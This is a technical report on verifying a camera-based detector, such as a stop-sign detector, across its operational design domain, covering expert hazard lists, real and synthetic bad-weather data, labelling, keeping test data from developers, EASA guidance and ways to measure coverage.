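The best evidence comes from Zendel and colleagues, who checked three public datasets for *stereo vision* against the CV-HAZOP catalogue. Stereo vision software compares the images from two cameras to work out how far away things are. Six experts went through the catalogue's 947 entries. They kept 289 as relevant, rejected 552, and set aside 106 because the images alone would not show whether the hazard was present. They then looked for at least one example of each relevant hazard in the datasets.

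| Dataset | Scenes | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury, 2006 | Indoor | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury, 2014 | Indoor | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | Roads | 76 | 26% |

No dataset could have scored 100%, because the 289 hazards covered both indoor and road scenes. But all three lacked many effects that can occur in either setting and that come from multiple light sources, the medium or the camera's sensor.

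The experts also outlined the part of each image that a hazard affected, so the researchers could test whether those parts were harder. Six stereo programs estimated the distances, and the researchers counted an estimate as wrong if the match between the two images was off by two pixels or more. In Zendel's account of the full analysis, the error rate inside the outlines was higher for every program on every dataset, at between 1.07 and 2.31 times the rate for all images in the dataset. The difference was statistically significant for five of the six programs. Boxes of the same size in random places were no harder than the images as a whole, so the small size of the outlined areas did not explain their higher error rates.

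This is good evidence that experts with a checklist can recognise hard parts of an image. It does not show how much the checklist helped, because no comparison group worked without one. The experts may also have outlined areas because they already knew that stereo programs perform poorly there.

In a later study of more stereo datasets, again including Middlebury and KITTI, Zendel's team reduced the catalogue to 117 hazards with more exact descriptions. They found 48 of these in the datasets and 50 in none of them. The rest apparently had examples that the team could not use, for instance because the affected area was too small or the experts disagreed. Several of the 50 missing hazards are ordinary for a car, such as dried mud on one lens, a cloud of leaves, or dirt spread differently over two cameras.

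Images with a hazard were over-represented among those on which the programs made the most errors. This held for every dataset and every program, including a neural network. The researchers also compared 13 hazard images from an animated film with 13 random images from the same film. Both sets separated the better programs from the worse ones about equally well, but each hazard image also came with a likely reason for the failure.

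Neither Zendel nor Sahu and Carlan compared failures that experts predicted with failures that an automatic search found in the same model, so their results cannot show which approach finds more failures or how often both find the same one. A fair comparison would give experts and a search the same number of test images, then count the distinct failures inside the ODD that each found. Zendel does give reasons not to rely only on the images with the worst scores. That selection depends heavily on how the testers measure errors, and it will contain many similar images if the dataset does.

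### Using experts to shorten the list

Experts can also remove cases. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) describe CACTus, a framework that combines expert judgement with combinatorial testing to reduce a large space of conditions to a manageable set of scenarios. They criticise it for not measuring how well those scenarios represent the space.

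Suppose a camera engineer says that glare at 30 and 60 degrees affects the stop-sign detector's lens in the same way. Merging the two levels reduces the table from 1,728 cells to 1,296. If the engineer is wrong, testers may miss a weakness at 60 degrees because they may take all their glare images at 30. The team should ask for stronger evidence before removing a case than before adding one, because wrongly removing a case can hide a failure, while wrongly adding one only wastes some images. Here, the team could compare the detector's scores at both angles on development data.

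Stefani and colleagues are cautious about using experts to estimate how common each condition is. They recommend using real data first, then simulations, then an assumption based on physics, and expert knowledge or existing standards only if all of these are unavailable. That order makes sense for estimating frequencies, since weather station records of fog are more accurate than people's memories, but it would make less sense for finding hard cases, because ordinary recordings contain so few of them.

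### Where experts go wrong, and what helps

People remember dramatic events more easily than dull ones. A test driver will mention the night the car braked for a carnival float, but may forget fifty evenings when it recognised a faded sign slightly too late. Incident records help correct this if someone reads all of them, not just the famous ones. The records also have gaps, because a car that misses a stop sign at an empty junction may leave no report. Guide words help because they make people consider dull conditions as well.

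Experts also tend to judge difficulty by how hard a scene is for a person to see. A camera engineer on the panel can correct some of these judgements. Looking at raw frames also helps, because the panel will see that the camera handles some dark scenes well and fails to capture the sign clearly in some bright ones. The experts can also predict which of 50 development images the detector will miss, then compare their predictions with the results. If a group does no better than chance, the team should give that group's other suggestions less weight.

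Experts' blind spots are harder to notice when the whole group shares them. Specialists in testing, analysis and computer vision compiled CV-HAZOP, and such a group knows a lot about equipment such as lenses but very little about objects in the scene, such as hedges. A mixed panel helps, but its members must also work alone before they meet, because otherwise the first or most senior person to speak can influence everyone else. For CV-HAZOP, at least three researchers covered each location, and the contributors compared their results only afterwards.

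Experts' separate lists also give a rough idea of how many hard cases are missing from all of them. Suppose one expert lists 20 hard cases, another lists 15, and 10 cases are on both lists. The first expert found 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If she found two-thirds of *all* the hard cases, there are about 30 in total (20 ÷ ⅔). The two experts have named 25 between them, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish are in a second catch.

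The estimate is too low if the experts think alike. If two camera engineers list 20 and 15 cases with 14 in common, the same calculation gives a total of about 21, so their combined list of 21 looks complete. A driver might still add ten more. A large overlap is reassuring only if the experts have different backgrounds, and even then it is not evidence about cases that nobody could have foreseen.

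Experts can also read the same entry differently. Zendel found that general descriptions were so open to interpretation that analysts could disagree about whether an image matched one. For the later study, the team agreed on a precise description of what each image had to show, and at least two people examined each dataset. Zendel also recommends revising a list after its first use, when misunderstandings become apparent. For example, "sign hard to see because of the sun" could become "sun within 10 degrees of the sign and not behind a cloud".

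A detector's developers often know the most about its weaknesses, but they are not supposed to see the verification data. They can give the panel a list of suspected weaknesses, as long as other people choose the images and keep them secret from the developers.

Every case, including those the panel rejects, should have a written record of who proposed it, why the detector might fail and why the condition is inside or outside the ODD. If the panel rejects flickering lamps because the camera's exposure is longer than one flicker, a later team can use the record to reopen the question if a new camera has a shorter exposure.

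## Collecting, simulating and labelling the hard cases

Once the experts have asked for images of, say, 30 different signs in patchy fog, the team can wait for fog, search old recordings for it or produce it artificially. Artificial fog is easier to control, but a detector may respond to it differently than to real fog.

| Method | Main cost | What is real | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting on the road | Months of driving | Everything | The worst conditions never come |
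| Searching recorded data | Search and labelling | Everything | Few matches, and no measurement of the condition |
| Staging on a track or in a weather chamber | Hiring the facility | Sensor and objects | Uneven rain or fog, and few different scenes |
| Altering existing images | Little per image | The original scene | Wrong distances or colours |
| Simulating | Building the virtual world | Nothing | Scenes simpler than real streets |
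| Generating with a neural network | Computing, then checking each result | Sometimes the original video | The network redraws or removes the sign |

### Finding real bad weather

Only real roads provide complete realism, but testers cannot control the weather on them. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, add that fog keeps people at home, so foggy images contain fewer vehicles and pedestrians than clear ones. The public test sets are small. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*.

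Stop signs don't move, so a team can improve its chances of recording them in fog by planning a route in advance. It can choose 30 signs, film them in clear weather and send a car round the same route whenever fog is forecast. The clear recordings will also help with labelling.

Searching existing recordings is faster. *BTSeg* (2023) describes ACG, a test set drawn from four public datasets. It contains 121 images of fog, 225 of rain, 276 of snow and 300 of night, including combinations such as rain at night, which ACDC lacks. But the yield can be very low. Sakaridis and colleagues counted 23 images with fog among the about 10,000 in BDD100K that have pixel-level labels.

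Old recordings also seldom include a measurement of the weather. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) sorts the images in a public dataset only into "clear" and "rainy", because weather stations reported hourly averages, which were too coarse to give the rainfall rate for each image. Such images can fill a level called "rain", but nobody can tell how close the rainfall was to the limit of the ODD.

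A company with many cars on the road can search its own recordings. If the cars save video only after hard braking or when the driver takes over, the recordings will leave out signs that the detector missed without either happening. It is better to start from a map of known stop signs and look for every time a car passed one on a foggy day, whether or not the detector found the sign.

### Making weather on a track or in a chamber

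A weather chamber suits a test that needs many levels of fog. For *Pixel-Accurate Depth Evaluation in Realistic Driving Scenarios* (2019), researchers measured each scene in clear air, then filled the chamber with fog. As the fog slowly cleared, they recorded the scene at 17 levels of visibility, from 20 to 100 metres in steps of 5. They did this for four scenes, by day and by night. Making the same recordings on a road would take years, because researchers would have to wait for the right fog.

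A fog chamber can be too short for a test. Mohamed and Huang mention one 30 metres long, which has no room for a sign 80 metres away. A test team could reproduce the loss of light by making the fog thicker. By the formula for uniform fog, the camera receives 5% of the light from a sign at 30 metres in 30-metre visibility, the same share as from a sign at 80 metres in 80-metre visibility. But the nearer sign looks almost three times as wide, so the team would also need a model sign three-eighths of the normal size. Some sites are long enough to avoid this problem. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) lists a Korean test road 600 metres long with artificial rain, fog and snow.

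Artificial rain often differs from what the operator set. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from two European facilities, CARISSMA and PAVIN.

| Facility | Rain setting (mm/h) | Measured average (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
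| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

If an ODD allows rain up to 50 mm/h, a team that relied on the rain setting at CARISSMA would think it had tested at that limit when it had tested at only 31 mm/h.

The nozzles can also create patterns in the data that would not occur in natural rain. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues review, a lidar received fewer points from a target as the rain increased, then more again at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the increase to the nozzles, which were arranged differently for each setting, changing the size and spread of the drops. Anyone who saw only the rain settings might have concluded that the lidar works better in extreme rain.

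Xia and colleagues measured the rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found it uneven even at a single setting. They therefore describe the rain along the path between sensor and target by the real rainfall rate it corresponds to, the uncertainty of that rate, and how closely the drops match real ones in size and speed. The rain along their two preferred paths corresponded to 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), filmed under sprinklers at CARISSMA, likewise records drop sizes, wind and visibility and compares the sprinkler rain with data from real rain.

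### Altering, simulating and generating images

To add fog to a clear photograph, a program needs the distance to every object, which the photograph doesn't contain. Some programs take the distances from a lidar, but its range is limited, so distant buildings and the sky can stay clear in what should be thick fog. Mohamed and Huang instead use a neural network that estimates distances from the photograph. The network makes mistakes on glass and fine details, which leaves the fog inconsistent there. Other programs give the fog a blue or green tint.

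Night is harder than fog to simulate in a daytime photograph, because darkening the image does not add light from street lamps or the reflection of headlights off signs.

A simulator calculates the whole scene, so it can record every distance exactly and repeat a drive with only the fog changed. *FogDrive* (2026) presents a dataset made this way, with fog at three calibrated densities, and warns that any result should be confirmed on real measurements before it is applied to real fog. The simulated traffic is also simpler than real traffic. The vehicles all have four wheels and follow the same driving policy, and the dataset has no labels yet for pedestrians or cyclists.

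Newer generative models can change the weather in real driving videos. They are hard to train because few pairs of videos show the same drive in clear and bad weather. *RealWeather* (2026) pairs real videos with artificial clear-weather versions to train a model that can add or remove bad weather. *DriveCtrl* (2026) instead makes simulator videos look real. It argues that such videos need checks on the shape of the scene, movement and usefulness for training, as well as on appearance.

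Shape matters most for the stop-sign detector. A generative model might straighten a bent sign or turn its lettering into nonsense, and the video could still look convincing. The generated fog would also have no stated visibility. Mohamed and Huang left generative models out of one comparison because such models generally do not let the user set the visibility.

### How results on artificial and real conditions compare

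Most experiments on this question compare several models to see whether those that do well in artificial bad weather also do well in real bad weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, ran the largest comparison of this kind for models that label every pixel. They trained the models on clear images, then tested them on ACDC and on clear images with 15 standard alterations, such as blur, snow and fog. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on the altered images predict scores on ACDC perfectly, and 0 would mean that they don't help predict them.

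| Artificial alteration | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow worked best, although it looks different from real snow. Artificial fog was a worse guide to real fog than artificial frost was. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation between models that the artificial scores account for, is 75% for snow and 12% for fog.

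Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. Their own table of conditions shows that this is too strong for anyone testing fog or night. A high correlation would not be enough for a safety case either, because models can keep the same order while their scores change. If every model scored 20 points higher in artificial fog than in real fog, the correlation would be 1, but a detector that scored 0.92 in artificial fog would score 0.72 in real fog.

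Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on up to 270,000 images, either clear or with artificial fog, and tested them on real foggy images from another dataset.

| Training images | Mean average precision in real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.065 |
| Artificial fog of one density | 0.063 |
| Artificial fog of mixed densities | 0.059 |

Training on artificial fog did not improve detection in real fog. The two fog-trained detectors scored about 0.32 on artificial fog but about 0.06 on real fog. That drop can't be attributed to the fog's realism alone, because the cameras and places changed too. All three real-fog scores are also so low that a small benefit might not have shown. Still, another fog program gave the same result, with a score of 0.060 whether or not the training included artificial fog.

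If the developers train the detector with the same fog simulator that the verification team uses to test it, the detector can learn to handle the simulator's fog and pass the test without getting any better at real fog.

Simulated images that look more realistic to people do not necessarily make better training data. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of fog images with the same visibility, one from their own program and one from an older program. People chose the new program's fog as more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. But when the researchers pretrained detectors on images from each program before training them on real fog, they found no significant difference in the results. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) reports that people rated simulated road images almost as natural as real ones, at 3.89 against 3.98, but a detector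 may depend on details that people do not notice.

The evidence is better for rain and blur. In the 2019 rain study, training on artificial rain improved object detection by 14.9% on 1,000 real rainy images. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every training method that helped with artificial image damage also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs. The gap therefore depends on the condition and the program, so a team has to measure it for each one it uses.

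### Checking an artificial condition before relying on it

Suppose the team wants to use a fog program for the stop-sign detector. It could check the program like this:

1. Compare simple properties of the artificial images, such as contrast, with those of real foggy images. For *CrowdCC* (2026), researchers required each level of artificial rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather on selected properties.
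2. Look at the images. Some may no longer show a sign, or may show a clear sky above thick fog.
3. Collect pairs of images that show the same signs in clear weather and in real fog, and measure the visibility.
4. Add artificial fog of the same visibility to the clear images.
5. Run the detector on all three versions, and compare which signs it misses as well as how many.

The first check takes little effort but is limited. *CrowdCC* reports that its own check does not show whether results carry over to real weather. The last step tests this directly. In this invented example, the detector finds 190 of 200 signs in clear weather.

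| | Missed in real fog | Found in real fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed in artificial fog** | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| **Found in artificial fog** | 26 | 144 | 170 |
| **Total** | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Artificial fog makes the detector miss 20 more signs and real fog makes it miss 40 more, so the program reproduces half of the loss. Of the 30 signs missed in artificial fog, 24 are also missed in real fog, so a failure on an altered image is a good reason to photograph that condition. A success is weaker evidence, because the detector found 170 signs in artificial fog but missed 26 of them (15%) in real fog.

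ACDC already has pairs of this kind, but the windscreen could account for part of any difference, because Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera in front of it in clear weather and behind it in fog, rain and snow.

The check also covers only the levels of fog in the pairs. If visibility in the pairs was never below 150 metres, the team still doesn't know how realistic the program's fog is at 80 metres. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to identify the gaps between a simulation and the real world and to show that those gaps do not matter for safety. A team that cannot do this at the limit of the ODD should report the results on artificial data separately and treat the real condition as untested.

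### Labelling what the image does not show

Testers compare the detector's output with labels, which people usually add by looking at the image. In thick fog, a person may not see the sign either, and the resulting labelling errors tend to make the detector look more accurate than it is.

Suppose 100 images of thick fog each contain one sign, and the labeller can see 80 of them. The detector finds 76 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20. Measured against the labels, it found 76 of 80 signs, or 95%, which meets the requirement, but it actually found 80 of 100. The four signs that only the detector found also count as false detections. The labeller would have missed almost nothing in clear images, so labelling errors are concentrated in the cells that the stress set is meant to test.

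Sakaridis and colleagues dealt with this by labelling in two stages. Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the bad-weather image. They then filled gaps and corrected mistakes using a clear image of the same place, matched by GPS, and the video the bad-weather image came from. Anything still unclear stayed unlabelled. The researchers also stored a map of the pixels whose label changed between the stages, to mark what people could not identify from the image alone. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours for the dataset. BDD100K's makers had labelled bad-weather images in the same way as clear ones, and Sakaridis and colleagues consider those labels unreliable.

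Drawing a box round a sign is much quicker than labelling every pixel, and the same method of using a clear recording works well. The clear recording shows where the sign is. The sign also becomes visible through the fog as the car approaches, so the labeller can start from a near frame and work back. However, a clear recording from another day will not show the same pedestrians or a branch that has grown since.

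Data from another sensor can help people label hard cases. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* describes the DENSE dataset, which combines ordinary cameras with a lidar, a far-infrared camera and a weather station. But fog weakens a lidar's signal too, and radar can detect a metal plate but not the markings on it. In a staged scene, the team knows what is there because it placed the objects.

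Altered and simulated images are useful largely because they come with labels. But added fog can hide a sign completely, leaving a label for something no camera could detect. If that fog is inside the ODD, the sign should still count as missed, because a real car would still have to stop. It helps to mark such signs as "not visible" and report the score with and without them. If a generative model has removed a sign from the image, the team should delete the sign's label.

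Labellers need a rule for boxing partly hidden signs. Paterson and colleagues require the box to contain the entire stop sign, however much of it is hidden. If a labeller boxes only the visible half and the detector correctly boxes the whole sign, the overlap is 0.5, and any stricter threshold would count the correct detection as a miss.

Cappi and colleagues want experts to write the labelling instructions and check a representative sample of the labels. They also recommend assigning images to labellers at random, because someone who has labelled fifty similar images in a row may stop looking carefully. They describe a common shortcut of checking only the labels of images on which the model did worst. In a test set this would skew the result, because it removes failures that were really label errors but never finds the signs that the labeller and the detector both missed. The team should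 also check some apparent successes, and take a separate sample from each hard condition.

### Keeping the hard cases from the developers

Verification data stay hidden because developers can easily remove a failure they have seen without fixing its cause. In an invented example, the detector misses 12 of 30 half-hidden signs in fog. The developers add the 12 images to the training data and retrain the detector, which then finds all 30 signs. The verification team photographs 30 other half-hidden signs in similar fog, and the detector misses 11. It has learned something about the 12 images, perhaps the shape of a particular hedge, but almost nothing about half-hidden signs in fog. Without the new photographs, the team would have reported that the detection rate rose from 60% to 100%, instead of to 63%.

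Developers can adapt to the verification data without seeing any of the images. If they submit 20 versions of the detector and keep the one with the best verification score, they are partly selecting for luck. Suppose each version really finds 80% of foggy signs. On 30 images, the chance that at least one version finds 28 or more is about 60%, if their errors are independent. This is another reason to delay verification until the developers have chosen their model. The log should also record every run.

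Near-duplicate images also leak between the development and verification data. A car at 50 km/h takes almost six seconds to cover the last 80 metres to a sign, and a camera recording 30 frames a second takes about 170 pictures of the sign in that time. If a program splits the frames at random, nearly every sign will appear in both sets, and the detector can pass by recognising the place.

Cappi and colleagues advise against splitting consecutive frames between sets. In ACDC, any two images from the same recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. This spacing is not enough for stop signs, because two images taken 50 metres apart could show the same sign, one from 75 metres away and the other from 25. Sakaridis and colleagues also divided ACDC's sets by geography, so that the sets do not overlap in location even between different conditions. A stop-sign team should do the same, so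 that a sign in the foggy verification images does not also appear in the clear training images.

Altered copies belong in the same set as their originals, as Cappi and colleagues recommend. Otherwise developers could train a model on a clear photograph and then test it on the same photograph with fog added.

Public datasets are a weak source of hidden data because the developers may have already used them, or started from a network that was trained on them. In Paterson and colleagues' worked example, the developers can start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, so the verification team needs to know which images that network was trained on. New recordings from other towns are safer, as long as the camera matches the one on the car.

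### When a failed case has to be used for training

Hiding the test data from the developers makes it harder for them to know what to fix when the detector fails. Cappi and colleagues let the test team decide how much to tell them. A description of the conditions is often enough, for example "signs at least 30% covered, in visibility below 150 metres". The developers can then collect their own images of that kind, and any improvement is more likely to apply to all such images.

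Sometimes the case itself is too valuable to withhold, perhaps because it comes from an accident or because nobody has other images of the condition. The team can then release it in this way:

1. Move the case to the development data for good, with all frames and altered copies of it and every other image of the same sign.
2. Record in the log what moved, when and why.
3. Replace it with several new cases of the same class, from other places.
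4. Test the retrained detector on the new cases, and on the rest of the verification data in case something else has got worse.
5. Keep the released case as a routine check that the old fault has not returned, but leave it out of the verification score.

The third step is slow if the team has to wait for more fog, so it is better to collect a reserve at the start. A team that photographs 90 foggy signs can use 30 for the first verification and keep 60 sealed for two more rounds. If the system fails in fog again after the reserve has run out, the team will have to wait for more foggy weather before the next verification.

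## Measuring how much of the domain a test set covers

After collection, the team has to check which conditions the images contain. The collection plan is not enough evidence because, for example, fog may have lifted before the camera arrived.

### What the aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the second issue of its concept paper on AI. The guidance covers systems that assist people or share work with them under human oversight. It gives an early view of what applicants may have to show, which EASA says is not yet definitive.

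EASA wants the data to be complete and representative. *Completeness* is the degree to which the data contain all the relevant conditions and combinations of the ODD. *Representativeness* is the degree to which they follow the distribution of conditions stated for the ODD. A set with one image of every cell would be complete but not representative, because some cells are much more common than others in ordinary driving.

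| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07 | Check the data against their requirements throughout collection and preparation, including completeness and representativeness |
| DM-08 | Look again at the ODD, and confirm that the test set covers all of it to the necessary level |
| LM-16 | Confirm that testing of the trained model is complete, with its performance evaluated over all pairs of ODD parameters |
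| IMP-12 | Confirm the same for the component that will go into the aircraft, again over all pairs |

To measure completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of ranges, and counting the data points in each box. These boxes are the same as the cells of the stop-sign table. To measure representativeness, it suggests standard statistical tests on simple parameters such as altitude or time of day. It warns that such parameters may describe images too superficially, since nobody can list every possible background. It also tells applicants to set their requirements before they choose a technique, so that they don't settle on a measure just because their existing data passes it.

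The phrase "all pairs of ODD parameters" could mean pairs of parameters or pairs of their levels. The stop-sign detector has six parameters, which form 15 pairs of parameters but 183 pairs of levels. Under the first interpretation, a team could report one score for fog and light together and claim to have covered that pair without a single image of thick fog in the dark. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) take the phrase to mean pairwise combinatorial coverage, which would require all 183. This interpretation is more useful, although the number of pairs of levels still depends on how finely the applicant divides each parameter.

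DM-08 is hard to apply to a stress set, which is deliberately unrepresentative. One set could in principle be both representative and complete, but it would be very large. At the illustrative rates used earlier, 8 in 10,000 images show a half-hidden sign in fog, so a team would need about 37,500 images to get 30 of them in their natural proportion. A team needs fewer images if it keeps a representative set and a stress set, checks the distribution of the representative one, and checks completeness over both. EASA's wording, "the necessary level", seems to allow this, but an applicant would be wise to agree it with EASA beforehand.

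EASA says applicants should ideally collect test data from the real world and add synthetic data where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of flight. At those limits, a team is also least likely to have real data to check the synthetic data against.

EASA supported MLEAP, a two-year EU-funded research project run by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, to find workable methods. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. The consortium tried methods on three tasks: transcribing air traffic control instructions, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. No method was sufficient on its own. Most had been designed for other purposes, and all needed experts to interpret the results. The consortium recommends specifying the data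 from the ODD, then using the trained model's behaviour to find gaps in the specification.

EASA had hoped that applicants could learn from MLEAP when to use each method. The project's results fall short of that, so any single percentage in an approval document needs an explanation next to it.

EASA is now turning the guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07 (EASA, 2026). EASA describes the notice's content as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act, so the main change from the guidance is in legal status. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying the framework will at first limit how critical an AI system may be and will prevent safety-related systems from learning continuously. The 2024 guidance already excluded systems that learn in service.

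Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as its expected date. EASA (2026) has also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds further AI techniques and advanced automation, and took comments on it until 12 August.

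### Attaching conditions to each image

To count the images that show thick fog, the team needs each image tagged with its conditions. The tags can come from people, weather records or another model.

People can judge fairly well from an image how damaged a sign is or how much of it a branch covers, but not how thick the fog is.

A program can instead match the time and position of each image to the records of the nearest weather station. These records are measurements, but the weather at the station may differ from the weather at the sign. The sun's position is much easier to determine, because it can be calculated from the time and place. If the team also knows which way the camera was pointing, it can calculate the glare angle, although it still has to check for clouds.

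*Vision-language models*, which answer questions about an image in words, can tag a large collection quickly. The team asks the model the same questions about every image, such as whether there is fog and whether anything hides part of the sign. The team should then compare a sample of the answers with tags from careful people, separately for each condition, because a model that recognises night almost perfectly may still confuse thin fog with an overcast sky.

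Tagging errors tend to make coverage look better than it is. Suppose a test set includes 2,500 images taken at night, none of which shows thick fog. A tagger that wrongly reports thick fog in 1% of images without it will tag about 25 of these night images as foggy, so the set will appear to cover thick fog at night when it doesn't. To expect fewer than one such error, the team would need a false-tag rate below 1 in 2,500.

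The opposite error does less damage to the coverage figure. If the tagger misses the fog in one image, the pair disappears from the audit only when no other image contains it. The team then photographs a condition it already had. The error can still distort the scores, because a foggy image tagged as clear counts towards the results for clear weather. If the detector fails on that image, the failure lowers the score for clear weather instead of the score for fog.

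The easiest remedy is for a person to check every image in the cells with the fewest images, where a wrong tag matters most. Checking 25 images takes a few minutes.

### Auditing levels and pairs

Once the images are tagged, the simplest measure of coverage is the share of levels that have at least one image. It quickly reveals a condition that the collectors forgot, but not a missing combination of conditions.

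Three of the stop-sign dimensions, fog, ambient light and obscuration, have 10 levels between them, which give 33 pairs and 36 cells. In this invented set of 1,000 images, only eight of those cells contain any images.

| Fog | Light | Sign covered | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 0% | 700 |
| None | Bright | 0% | 120 |
| None | Dark | 0% | 90 |
| None | Normal | 10% | 40 |
| None | Normal | 50% | 15 |
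| Low | Normal | 0% | 20 |
| Medium | Normal | 0% | 10 |
| High | Normal | 0% | 5 |

All ten levels appear, so the share of levels present is 100%. The team sorts the same images by two dimensions at a time to find the missing pairs of levels.

| Fog | Normal light | Bright | Dark | Sign uncovered | 10% covered | 50% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 755 | 120 | 90 | 910 | 40 | 15 |
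| Low | 20 | **0** | **0** | 20 | **0** | **0** |
| Medium | 10 | **0** | **0** | 10 | **0** | **0** |
| High | 5 | **0** | **0** | 5 | **0** | **0** |

Twelve pairs are missing here. Another four are missing between light and obscuration, because every bright or dark image shows an uncovered sign. The 2-way coverage, the share of possible pairs that appear in the data, is therefore 17 out of 33, or 52%. The 3-way coverage is 8 out of 36, or 22%.

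This set varies one condition at a time and keeps the others normal. A collection plan that lists the conditions one by one can easily produce such a set, and nobody can tell from the list of levels that this has happened.

Six new test cases are enough to fill all 16 missing pairs:

| Fog | Light | Sign covered |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Bright | 10% |
| Low | Dark | 50% |
| Medium | Bright | 50% |
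| Medium | Dark | 10% |
| High | Bright | 10% |
| High | Dark | 50% |

The last case is the foggy, dark, half-hidden sign, which some other sets of six cases would omit. A list of missing pairs helps the collectors more than the percentage does, but they should still place the known hard combinations first, as in a covering array.

A pair counts as covered even if it has only one image, so an audit should also report image counts. The counts in the tables above show that thick fog has only five images.

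### Checking every cell of a collision-avoidance system

Covering only pairs is a compromise. A stricter alternative is to require at least one data point in every relevant cell. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They applied it to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend, using 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations.

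They divided each parameter into ranges of equal width, called bins, then merged all the bins of two parameters into one.

| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to the closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
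| Previous advice | 9 values | 9 | 1 |

The number of cells fell from 55,296,000 to 192,000. They then removed cells in which they considered a collision impossible or very unlikely. Two aircraft far apart in altitude cannot meet if too little time remains. At a vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft covers about 53 feet in a second. The researchers treat a vertical gap of under 100 feet as a near collision, so with *t* seconds left, only gaps up to

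100 + 53.3 × *t* feet

matter. With 10 seconds left, that is 633 feet. After about 26 seconds the formula reaches 1,500 feet, so it removes nothing for longer times. They also removed all encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.

| | All 192,000 cells | After removing cells |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that need data | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Cells with data | 6,455 | 2,001 |
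| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

Almost two million rows filled only 3% of the cells. This is no criticism of the simulations, which were not designed for coverage, but it shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its variety. Coverage fell after the removal because the removed cells included more than two-thirds of the filled ones. The most practical output is the list of empty cells, which the researchers can turn into new simulations.

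The method is a sound way to find gaps, but the claim that it preserves every safety-relevant combination seems too strong. If the aircraft are moving apart, a correct system gives no advice that brings them together, but a faulty one might tell the pilot to climb towards the other aircraft. A test set without those cells would never reveal the fault. The same problem arises with a sign detector tested only on images that contain signs.

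Most of the reduction comes from the two merged parameters, which cut the number of cells from 55 million to 192,000. Stefani and colleagues held the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed in these scenarios, and they argue that the previous advice is there for consistency and does not describe the encounter. But the previous advice is one of the system's inputs, so a system that responds correctly when it has given no advice might still respond wrongly after telling the pilot to descend. The merged cells would hide this difference.

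Their criterion is stricter than EASA's wording requires. The three remaining parameters have 100, 32 and 60 bins, which form 192,000 cells but only 11,120 pairs. The researchers regard a filled cell as proof only that somebody tested that region, since the model may have given the wrong answer there.

### Measuring coverage by shape and density

Bin edges are arbitrary, so two nearly identical images, one at 201 metres of visibility and the other at 199, may fall into different levels. Geometric measures avoid this by treating each image as a point in a space with one axis per condition. Stefani and colleagues summarise Hirschle and colleagues' 2024 comparison of such measures.

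| Measure | Typical calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Volume of the smallest dent-free shape around all points ÷ volume of the ODD | Ignores gaps inside the shape |
| Spheres around the points | Volume of the spheres ÷ volume of the ODD | Depends heavily on the chosen radius |
| Density estimate | Part of the ODD where the estimated density exceeds a minimum ÷ whole ODD | Depends on the smoothing and on the minimum |

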